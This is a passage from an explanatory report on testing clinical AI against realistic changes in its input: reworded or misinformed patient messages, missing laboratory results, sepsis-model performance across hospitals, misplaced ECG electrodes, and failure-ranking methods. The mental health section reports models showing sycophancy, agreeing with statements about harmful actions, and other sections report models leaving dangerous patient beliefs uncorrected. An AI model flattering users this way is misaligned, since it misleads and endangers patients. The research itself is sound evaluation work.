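The triage study grew out of a smaller one, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which used the same three questions to test four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 800 clinical texts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* also found that changes in gender and style affected models more than people. But the people were 36 medical students, who agreed with one another only moderately (0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The physicians in the later study agreed much more, at 0.81 to 0.87 on a similar scale, so that study offers a more reliable human comparison.

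The earlier dataset included one change that the later study left out. Two copies of GPT-4, playing doctor and patient, turned exam cases into conversations, and GPT-4 then summarised what the patient had said. These formats had little effect on the models' decisions, but the students recommended more care at home and fewer tests and referrals when they read the AI-written versions. They agreed with one another least on the summaries.

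The reason may be missing facts rather than style. The AI doctor stopped asking questions once it was confident of a diagnosis, so the conversation could easily have left out facts from the original case. Either explanation is a concern for a hospital that uses AI to summarise records. A summary can change clinicians' decisions even if every sentence in it is accurate, so a robustness test of such a tool should check whether clinicians make the same decisions from the summary as from the full notes.

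Clinicians' notes also vary in wording, and one may record "fever" where another records "pyrexia". Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports that models performed better with such synonyms than with reordered sentences. The study used exam questions and outdated models such as GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence about how a current model handles real notes.

### False claims do more damage than plain language

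*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, July 2026) compared lay language with misinformation. One version of the prompts replaced medical terms with everyday ones, and the other put a false health claim before the question. Zhao and Yang tested four small models, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano, on 100 items from each of three collections: questions about medical research, medical exam questions, and tweets to sort by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines.

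Rewording in lay language lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and false claims lowered it by 7.2. The drop from false claims ranged from 2.4 points for Llama to 12.4 for Mistral. These figures for individual models are imprecise because each model had 300 items, and the confidence intervals did not overlap only for Mistral.

A model's answers can be less stable than its accuracy suggests. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes after a perturbation. When the perturbation was a false claim, the flip rate was about 19.5% for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano, though their accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points, respectively. The flip rate is higher because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, or from a wrong answer to the right one.

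The false claims were not much like a patient's beliefs. Software matched them to questions by shared vocabulary, so some were barely relevant. For example, three models changed a correct answer about lung cancer survival after reading a claim about triage in intensive care. Each claim also came with a warning that evidence did not support it, which a patient who believed the claim would not add. Zhao and Yang therefore measured something closer to distraction, which affected the models despite the warnings.

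Swapping single terms in an exam question for lay ones probably makes everyday language look easier for AI to handle than it is, because the question still gives a complete, well-ordered account of the case, which few patients provide. Even these swaps occasionally caused errors. In one question about a blood clot, two models no longer answered correctly after the names of laboratory tests were replaced.

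*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks changes in wording by difficulty. Each question starts as a clean version, P0. P1 makes the wording vague or colloquial, such as "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function. P2 adds plausible details that should not affect the decision, and P3 adds a false or misleading premise. Each question keeps the same marking scheme at every level, so the scores are comparable.

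All 92 of the framework's published questions come from one guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, although the framework could apply to any specialty and its illustrations mention diabetes drugs and heart attacks. Chen and colleagues reported the effect of the changes for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since superseded. On questions that asked for a treatment decision, of which there were only 17, it scored 0.62 out of 1 with clean wording, 0.60 with irrelevant details and 0.33 with a false premise. Some of the fall is due to the marking, which gave zero to any answer that accepted a dangerous premise, whatever else it got right.

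Neither study is strong alone, but they used different models, questions and methods, and both found that false statements did more harm than clumsy wording. Chen and colleagues call P3 "adversarial", which may lead a clinic to dismiss it as a concern for security staff, but patients often repeat false claims in good faith.

### Oncology: what patients wrongly believe about treatment

Cancer patients pick up beliefs about treatment from friends, relatives and the internet. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three cancer physicians to rate answers to 25 questions from a cancer support website, without telling them who or what had written each answer. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, well above the 3.20 for the medical social workers who had originally replied. But the physicians noticed that models often didn't correct mistakes in the questions they answered.

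In one case, the writer's 70-year-old mother had advanced lymphoma, and her companions had told her that she would get no treatment because of the stage. The writer asked what to expect. The model responded kindly and described palliative care, but it did not mention that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. The family might therefore have given up on treatment that could save her.

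To test whether language models detect false assumptions in patients' questions, Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer and had models turn them into such questions. They kept the questions whose false assumption a model had failed to detect. Physicians then checked 888 of these and rejected 303. Some were invalid because the supposed myth did not fit the patient's situation. For example, telling patients that surgery is not the only option corrects nothing if their doctors have already chosen surgery and begun it.

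On the remaining 585 questions, the best of the original models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected the false assumption 27.2% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers the physicians had rated highly, did so 15.4% of the time. The models did worst on questions about side effects that patients wrongly thought inevitable, such as needing a colostomy bag for life after bowel cancer. A later version of *Cancer-Myth* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none exceeded 43%.

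These percentages show that a model can give good general advice about cancer and still leave a dangerous belief uncorrected. They do not estimate how often a model would fail real patients, because the questions were chosen for their difficulty.

A warning in the model's instructions improves accuracy but also causes false alarms. With the best instructions, accuracy on the 585 questions rose to 80%, but the models also flagged false assumptions in 41% of a separate set of questions that contained none. If 100 of every 1,000 questions to a clinic rested on a false belief, a model with those rates would correct 80 of them and wrongly challenge about 369 of the other 900. An oncology specification therefore needs sound questions as well as mistaken ones, just as the pharmacy test needed patients who could safely take ibuprofen.

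The myths would have to come from each specialty. A cardiology service might test the belief that patients can stop taking statins once their cholesterol is normal, and a model's score on oncology myths would be a poor predictor of the result.

### Mental health: typing errors and signs of danger

In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on eight aspects of mental health support, including robustness. They altered characters, words and sentences at three levels of intensity, then had the models classify online posts by disorder or respond to someone who needed emotional support.

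All the models classified posts less accurately as the noise increased. The score for Simpsybot, a specialised counselling model, fell from 0.50 to 0.21. In the support conversations, which GPT-4.1 rated on a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score dropped the most, from 4.59 to 1.92. Specialised models were generally steadier in these conversations.

People in distress mistype, so some of this noise is realistic, but it is unlikely to be what worries counsellors most. They have to notice when someone hints at suicide without saying so, and avoid agreeing with a belief that is making the person worse. High-intensity noise can also make a message hard for anyone to understand. A model that sensibly asked what the person meant might then lose marks for empathy.

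Xiong and colleagues tested issues closer to a counsellor's concerns under other headings, without the added noise. Most models often classified violent thoughts as no crisis. The team also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, using statements about harmful or irresponsible actions. GPT-4o mini declined to endorse the statement in only 36.0% of cases, and about half the models declined in fewer than half.

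A more useful robustness test would combine the two. It could express the same suicidal intent plainly, in slang, as a joke, and in a passing remark at the end of a long message about work, then measure how often the model detects the danger. Experienced counsellors would have to confirm that each version conveys a similar risk, because a joke may not reflect real intent. The test would also need messages in which someone uses dark humour but is in no danger. Otherwise, a model that treated every patient as suicidal would pass.

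### What people leave out

All these tests rewrite or add to a message that somebody else prepared. In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in which people wrote their own messages. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and asked them to act as though it were happening to them at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

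When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

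Participants often gave the models too little information, and many did not use relevant information the models gave them. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Across the whole study, the models brought up a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones.

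In the most alarming pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference could come from the wording or from variation in how the model answers the same message. A tester would have to send each message many times to find out which.

The study also casts doubt on cheaper substitutes for human testers. Models' scores on matching exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. Language models playing the patients got better results than real people did, and their results were only weakly related to people's results. A set of rewritten messages can still show whether a particular change affects a model, but it can't predict how well the public will do with a chatbot, because it leaves out what people forget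 to mention and what they do with the advice. Even this study didn't capture the effects of real fear or pain, because the participants were acting.

In emergency departments, the order of the facts matters as well as their completeness. Patients give a main reason for coming, known as the chief complaint, and the rest emerges from questions, measurements and tests. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage in stages by removing or delaying the chief complaint, withholding other information and jumbling the sequence. The models relied too heavily on the chief complaint and did not properly use later information. A specification for emergency triage could require the same final decision when identical facts are presented in different orders, much as the pharmacy test moved the mention of warfarin from the first message to the tenth.

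### Results for newer models

None of these studies of wording included the strongest models of late 2026. The closest were GPT-5 in *Cancer-Myth* and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the mental health benchmark. The rise from 27.2% to at most 43% on *Cancer-Myth* suggests some progress but may overstate it, because the benchmark used questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already failed, which put those older models at a disadvantage.

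Researchers have tested newer models on other clinical text. *PSEBench* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 other models triage reports of patient-safety events. These reports describe what went wrong in someone's care, so the scores reveal little about how the models would respond to a frightened patient's message. Zeng and colleagues' study of outdated recommendations is closer to the problem of false beliefs. In that study, even GPT-5.6 Sol, in October 2026, often failed to incorporate a revision fully. Stronger models may therefore still struggle when a message contains something that is no longer true, even if words like "really" or "maybe" no longer cause them to make errors.

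## Which changes matter in patient records and monitoring signals?

In intensive care, emergency medicine and cardiology, much of the AI takes tables and waveforms as input, such as laboratory results, drug orders, diagnosis codes and heart traces. Robustness researchers have given waveforms little attention, and physiological signals made up only 41 of the 526 combinations that Balendran and colleagues counted. A radiologist can usually see that a scan is blurred, but a table looks much the same after a laboratory changes its units or doctors start ordering a test for different reasons. To design a realistic test, an evaluator has to know how the hospital produced the numbers.

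### Why results are missing

Doctors often order a lactate test when they fear a patient is seriously ill, because lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A missing result may therefore mean that the patient looked well. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that, for 233 of 272 tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with three-year survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

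*Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a review of critical care, reports that more than 80% of values are missing for some variables. The gaps become more informative on the second and third days, when clinicians order tests more selectively. But *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* notes that critically ill patients may be unable to undergo certain tests, so sometimes the sickest patients have the gaps.

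Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms of missing data. As *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) defines them, values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap depends on nothing in the data, missing at random if it depends only on recorded values, and missing not at random if it depends on unrecorded values. Testers often delete values completely at random because it is easy. An invented emergency department with 1,000 patients, 100 of them seriously ill, shows why this is a problem.

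| Invented example | Seriously ill, no lactate result | Others, no lactate result | Share of patients without a result who are seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose whom to test | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| Software deletes the same number at random | 73 | 657 | 10% |

Both versions have 730 missing results. When doctors choose whom to test, a missing result suggests that the patient is not seriously ill, and a model can learn this. Random deletion leaves 73 seriously ill patients without a result instead of 10, which is closer to the effect of a broken laboratory machine than to a doctor's judgement. It also doesn't simulate a likely policy change, in which the department starts testing everyone on arrival. The share of tested patients who are seriously ill would then drop from 33% to 10%, and a model that treats a test order as a sign of serious illness would overestimate their risk.

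*Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a review of 46 studies on filling gaps in health records, in which the most common way to simulate missing data was to delete values completely at random (63%). Keeping only patients with complete records is no better, because the test set would then contain too many sick people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that patients with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

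### When ordering habits change

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a hospital changes whom it tests and when. It uses records of 31,692 intensive-care patients from one American hospital between 2001 and 2012, covering 21 laboratory tests. Weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients, perhaps because fewer staff were available.

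The team trained one set of survival models on weekday admissions and another on the same number of weekend admissions, then tested both on other weekend patients. They scored the models with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die sooner. Among models that ignored ordering patterns, those trained on weekdays scored 0.016 lower than those trained on weekends. The gap was 0.011 when the models also received markers for missing tests and the time since the last measurement. It was also 0.011 for the team's own design, which learned to predict both survival and the next tests.

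Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring ordering patterns makes models less transferable. The evidence is weak, because the differences between models are smaller than the standard deviation of each loss, about 0.01. Weekend patients may also differ in ways other than their tests. Even so, discarding ordering patterns, which developers often do in the hope of making a model more robust, brought no visible benefit here.

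Developers can also create this kind of shift. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) warns that they sometimes avoid missing data by building a model with measurements that will not be available when clinicians use the model.

### Codes, units and treatment rules

American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to the much larger ICD-10 set in October 2015. A model that relied on an old code would have found no new cases after that date, even though patients still had the disease. New record software can have a similar effect if it stores blood pressure in a field that the model does not read.

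Differences in how data are recorded can be hard to distinguish from differences in patients. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one dataset and from 0 to 10% in the others. The researchers suspect that laboratories reported the values differently, but they did not trace the cause. Converting the units might remove such a shift entirely, so the units are worth checking before retraining a model.

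Changes to treatment rules matter when a model uses clinicians' actions as inputs. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-software company Epic released in 2018, used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. If a hospital tells doctors to start antibiotics earlier, or to wait until a test confirms infection, the model's scores will change even if the patients are the same.

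### One sepsis model in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers checked whether high scores came before the patient met standard criteria for sepsis.

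| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Score threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The second version outperformed the first everywhere (the first had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84), but its performance still varied widely. Wong and colleagues suggest that patient mix was the main reason. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission, which makes it harder to predict. The table fits that explanation. Missing blood counts may also have contributed, but they don't explain the ranking well, since MetroHealth had the second-highest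 exclusion rate and the best AUROC. Four health systems are too few to separate the causes.

These differences remained even though every site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital should not borrow another's threshold. For example, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

The exclusions also make the model look more useful than it was. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699). The lower figure matters for emergency departments that are slow to run blood counts.

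Changes in treatment can affect the reference labels too. The criteria counted patients as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a campaign to take more cultures could raise the number of recorded sepsis cases even if the patients had not changed. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the new model came into use.

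Comparisons between sites or years also have to use the same unit of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same Epic model had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately.

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* gives a cleaner measure of how much performance a model loses in a new setting, because the researchers first tested models without any local adjustment. A neural network trained on an American intensive-care dataset had an AUROC of 0.676 on Swiss patients, compared with 0.748 for the same design trained on Swiss data. On American patients, the Swiss-trained model scored 0.665, compared with 0.750 for the American-trained one. The American-trained model still did much better on Swiss patients than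 a model trained on only 5% of the Swiss data, which scored 0.567.

The study did not isolate the cause of the fall, but it shows how significance tests can mislead a search for one. The two American datasets differed significantly from each other on 29 of 48 variables, more than in either comparison with the Swiss dataset. Yet they were the most alike in the size of their differences, with only seven variables showing a medium or large gap, compared with 16 and 18 in the Swiss comparisons. Even trivial differences are statistically significant in datasets this large, so evaluators should look at the size of a shift before deciding to test it.

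*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a 2021 emergency triage model whose AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.75 at another site, and attributes the drop to patient mix.

### Electrodes in the wrong place

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six on the chest. The machine combines their signals into 12 views called leads. Three of them are simple differences between the left arm (LA), right arm (RA) and left leg (LL):

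I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA, III = LL − LA

If a nurse swaps the two arm cables during an ECG, lead I turns upside down and leads II and III change places, so a tester can reproduce the mistake exactly from a correct recording. This doesn't work for a chest electrode placed too high, because the correct recording has no measurement from that spot.

*Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of swapped cables and noise on AiTiALVSD version 1.00.00, software that uses an ECG to detect a weakly pumping heart (defined as an ejection fraction of 40% or less). The study used 681 ECGs from one South Korean hospital, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. Across 12 cable arrangements, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.971, and the share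 of cases detected ranged from 80.6% to 92.9%.

They also added six kinds of artificial noise. Baseline wander, a slow drift of the whole trace caused by breathing, movement or poor contact with the skin, made no clear difference. Electrical noise from muscles, which occurs when a patient shivers or tenses, led to more false alarms. Among the 583 patients without a weak heart, the share whom the software correctly cleared fell from 94.0% to 84.7%, which means about 89 false alarms instead of 35. The AUROC stayed at 0.950 or above under every kind of noise, so a tester who looked only at AUROC would have missed the problem.

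*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) also found that baseline wander did little harm to a model that classifies heartbeats. At the most severe level, the model's overall F1 score fell only from 0.848 to 0.843. Neither result covers the detection of heart attacks. Baseline wander could matter much more there, because detection often depends on whether one short segment of the trace sits slightly above or below the baseline.

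Lee and colleagues' results may be somewhat too favorable, because a quality check removed seven poor recordings before the tests began. Adding simulated noise to clean ECGs does not replace testing on those recordings.

### Electrodes that someone really moved

In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial ECG machine with built-in AI that estimates the risk that a patient has intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on a four-level scale. Thirty people each had 12 recordings, including one with the chest electrodes placed a rib space too high and one with them a rib space too low.

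Compared with the first standard recording, the risk changed by two or three levels in five people when the electrodes were too high and in seven when they were too low. It also changed that much in four people when the team repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later. Hamada and colleagues conclude that chest electrode position influences the result, but with 30 people, the difference between seven and four could easily be chance.

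The repeat recording is the most useful part of the design because, without it, all seven changes would have looked like the effect of misplaced electrodes. The software produced identical results when the team reanalysed stored ECGs, so the variation came from small differences between recordings. Any test that compares two recordings therefore needs a repeat under unchanged conditions.

### From the hospital ECG to the watch

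A smartwatch usually records a single lead, through less secure contact with the skin, and the wearer decides when to record. *From wrist to heart*, an October 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence for AI on such devices in atrial fibrillation. That makes sense, because the irregular timing of the beats is visible in one lead, whereas many other conditions change the shape of the trace in particular leads. The review found fewer prospective studies of those conditions on the intended device.

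Researchers often simulate a smartwatch ECG by removing leads from a hospital ECG. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* did this with 64,529 recordings and found that the AUROC for atrial fibrillation stayed above 0.94 when either of two leads was used alone. Removing leads tests the effect of losing information, but the remaining lead still comes from a hospital machine and a patient lying still.

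Adding simulated noise to clean signals doesn't fully reproduce real recordings. *From one to twelve* describes a model that reconstructs a 12-lead ECG from one lead. The correlation between its output and the real ECG was 0.673 on clean signals and slightly higher, 0.686, with mild random noise, so that test can hardly have been difficult for the model. The paper stresses that simulated noise cannot replace recordings from real wearables. Such recordings exist for some tasks. *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices* describes a study in which a 12-lead model adapted to Apple Watch ECGs detected weak heart pumping with an AUROC of 0.88.

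### What testers can simulate

| Change | Testers can simulate | Testers need real data for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results | A broken analyser or a discontinued test | New ordering habits, from another site or period |
| Codes and software | New units, renamed codes, empty fields | How staff use the new system, from after the switch |
| Patient mix | New proportions of familiar patients | Kinds of patients the hospital has not treated |
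| Treatment policy | Orders removed from the model's inputs | Patients' course under the new policy |
| ECG recording | Swapped limb cables, drift, added noise | Misplaced chest electrodes, wearable devices |

Testers can simulate a different patient mix fairly easily if the hospital already has enough patients of each kind. They can weight the results for each kind by its expected share, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. For a sepsis model, this weighting assumes that ward cases at the next hospital are like those at the first, which may be wrong if the next hospital performs transplants.

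A change in how common a disease is can be simulated in more than one way. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated adults with sore throats, includes tests of this change. In some of its simulated populations, the change altered the risk for patients with the same symptoms. In others, it altered how many people had the disease, and their symptoms changed accordingly. A model could perform well on one version of the change and poorly on the other. According to the benchmark's description, these tests are not external validation across actual clinics.

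A hospital without a partner site can look for natural experiments in its own records. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest comparing weekdays with weekends, or the months before and after new doctors start in July.

Changes in treatment policy are the hardest to simulate. A tester can delete an antibiotic order from a record, but the later temperatures and blood results still come from a patient who received the drug. Without it, the patient might have developed sepsis, so the correct answer for the model to predict might also be different. To learn how a model performs under a new antibiotic policy, evaluators need data from patients treated under it.

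## How can clinicians and evaluators decide which changes to test first?

A retinal screening service could test its AI on many kinds of photographs, including those from a new camera, those taken through small pupils or cataracts, and those that are off-centre. Twenty tests of 300 photographs each would need 6,000 reliably labelled photographs, more than most clinics could collect. Testers who have to choose may favour the changes that are easiest to simulate, much as researchers have often deleted laboratory results at random to simulate missing data.

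Radiotherapy departments can't check everything that might go wrong in a course of treatment, so many rank the possible failures and concentrate on the worst. An evaluator can adapt this procedure to clinical AI by mapping the workflow, listing the changes that could arise at each stage, rating them, and dividing the testing budget according to the ratings.

### Finding the candidates

Huq, Fraass and colleagues explain in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (2016), a guide from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, that radiotherapy errors come far more often from flaws in the overall process than from faulty equipment. A team therefore begins with a process map, a diagram of every step from the first consultation to the last treatment.

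A map for retinal screening might start when a receptionist books the patient. An assistant gives eye drops to widen the pupils and photographs each eye, software compresses and uploads the pictures, the AI grades them, and a nurse acts on the result. A shift can occur at any of these steps. If the practice stops giving drops to save time, for example, the AI will receive more photographs taken through small pupils.

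Staff can't list every change from memory. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two English hospital teams' lists of what could go wrong when staff give vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. Nine of the 22 relevant reports filed in the hospitals' incident database over three years described failures that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams may have overlooked omitted doses because the problem was so familiar.

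Incident reports have gaps too. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, note that staff may not report incidents because they lack time, feel guilty or fear the consequences. And if an AI misses eye disease, there may be no incident to report until the patient's sight worsens months later. Quality-control logs can fill some of these gaps, since they may record how many unusable photographs each camera takes and when the software changed. Watching the clinic at work can also show, for example, that an assistant dims the lights for one camera but not for another.

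The list also needs updating. Xian and colleagues propose learning from incident reports, which has a precedent in radiotherapy. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) describes a trial of an incident-reporting system linked to a department's database of possible failures.

### Occurrence, severity and detectability

Radiotherapy teams usually rate the items on their list with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed for military and industrial use. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found that 48 of 62 studies used FMEA much as Huq and colleagues describe it. The team gives each possible failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them to get a risk priority number (RPN):

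RPN = occurrence × severity × detectability

A high detectability score means the failure is *hard* to detect. The RPN ranges from 1, for a rare, harmless and obvious failure, to 1,000, for a common, catastrophic and hidden one. Huq and colleagues define the scores for radiotherapy as follows.

| Score | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability: share of failures that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
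| 1 | About 0.01% | No effect | About 0.01% |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | Limited side effects, or too little radiation to the tumour | About 2% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

This occurrence scale would not work for retinal photographs, because every shift that affects more than 5% of patients would score 10, however common it was. A screening service would need its own scale that reserves the top score for shifts that affect most patients.

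Huq and colleagues advise teams to score failures as if no special quality checks existed, because existing checks may be misplaced or ineffective. They also note that the largest errors aren't necessarily the riskiest. In their hypothetical example, small errors are common but harmless, while large ones are rare and easy to notice, so the RPN is highest for medium-sized errors. The same could be true of photographs. An assistant will retake a completely black picture but may upload one with a faint shadow, so moderate shadow may deserve more test cases than severe shadow.

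Teams differ on how high an RPN has to be before they act. In Hindmarsh and colleagues' review, 26 studies used a fixed cut-off, most often an RPN above 100. Another 20 took the highest-ranked failures, such as the top ten or the top 20%. One drawback of a percentage cut-off is that adding or removing items changes which others fall above it.

### An invented example with five shifts

Suppose a screening service in primary care uses AI to decide which people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist. Its team rates five shifts on its own ten-point scales. All the scores are invented.

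| Shift | Likely error | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pupil leaves part of the retina in shadow | Disease missed | 7 | 7 | 4 | 196 |
| Photograph is off-centre | Disease missed | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |
| Dust on the lens looks like bleeding | Healthy patient referred | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Replacement camera blurs fine blood vessels | Most dangerous stage missed | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |
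| Cataract makes the picture hazy | Disease missed | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |

The dusty lens and the replacement camera have the same RPN, even though the camera can do much more harm. Dust sends a healthy patient to an unnecessary appointment. The replacement camera can make the AI miss the most dangerous stage of diabetic retinopathy, when fragile new vessels grow on the retina and can bleed, and the patient could go blind. The camera's RPN is no higher than the lens's because only a few practices have bought one.

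A severity-first rule sorts the shifts by severity and uses the RPN only to break ties. The order becomes replacement camera, small pupil, off-centre photograph, cataract and dust. The camera moves up from joint third, and dust drops to last. As a compromise, Huq and colleagues recommend sorting the list once by RPN and once by severity, and using both versions. In this example, small pupils and the replacement camera would then come first.

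Such ties also occur in practice. In Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, nine physicists from cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 possible failures, two of which tied with an RPN of 72. Treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan had a severity of 9, while a collision between parts of the treatment machine had a severity below 8.

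Rangel and colleagues compared the RPN with "action priority", a look-up table from the car industry that gives the most weight to severity and the least to detectability. The table selected seven failures for action. The usual rules, which take the top quarter by RPN and any failure with a severity of 8 or more, selected the same seven plus 23 others. Rangel and colleagues prefer the table, partly because the usual rules took more than twice as long to apply.

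But the table left out 16 failures with a severity of 8 or 9, including the wrong treatment plan. Even when severity has the most weight, a low occurrence score can remove a catastrophic failure from the list. A screening service that wants to be sure of testing the replacement camera should therefore set a separate severity threshold.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

FMEA scores are ordinal, so they show order but not the distance between values. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues consider the RPN mathematically flawed for this reason. They point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and 24 combinations of scores produce an RPN of 72.

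Multiplying the scores also makes some small disagreements matter more than others. Raising the dusty lens's severity by one point increases its RPN from 144 to 192 and moves it into second place. An extra point for the replacement camera raises its RPN only to 160.

Huq and colleagues tie many of their scores to percentages, which makes them more meaningful. They also describe the scales as roughly logarithmic, so each extra point represents a similar proportional increase. But if all three scales were exactly logarithmic, the team should add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original quantities. In the invented example, addition would put the replacement camera first with 19 points, ahead of small pupils with 18.

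Many of the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed use the ranking mainly as a rough way to compare failures, which is reasonable. A team can use RPNs to structure a discussion, but it should not drop a shift just because its RPN is 98 and the cut-off is 100.

### Ranking by expected harm

Evaluators can avoid ordinal scores by estimating the harm that each shift is likely to cause:

expected harm = frequency × added error rate × harm per error

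Frequency here is the number of patients who could suffer the error. The added error rate is the extra share of them who would get a wrong result that staff don't catch, compared with patients photographed under normal conditions. Harm per error still depends on a value judgement. In the example, which again uses invented figures, an unnecessary referral counts as 1 point, missed disease as 20, and missing the most dangerous stage as 50.

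| Shift | Patients at risk of the error, per 10,000 screened | Added error rate (a guess) | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement camera | 20 | 30% | 50 | 300 |
| Small pupil | 120 | 2% | 20 | 48 |
| Cataract | 50 | 4% | 20 | 40 |
| Dust on the lens | 1,800 | 2% | 1 | 36 |
| Off-centre photograph | 80 | 1% | 20 | 16 |

The replacement camera now ranks first by a wide margin, while the off-centre photograph drops from second place under RPN to last. But this order depends heavily on the added error rate, which nobody knows before testing. If the camera's rate were 1% instead of 30%, its expected harm would be 10 and it would rank last.

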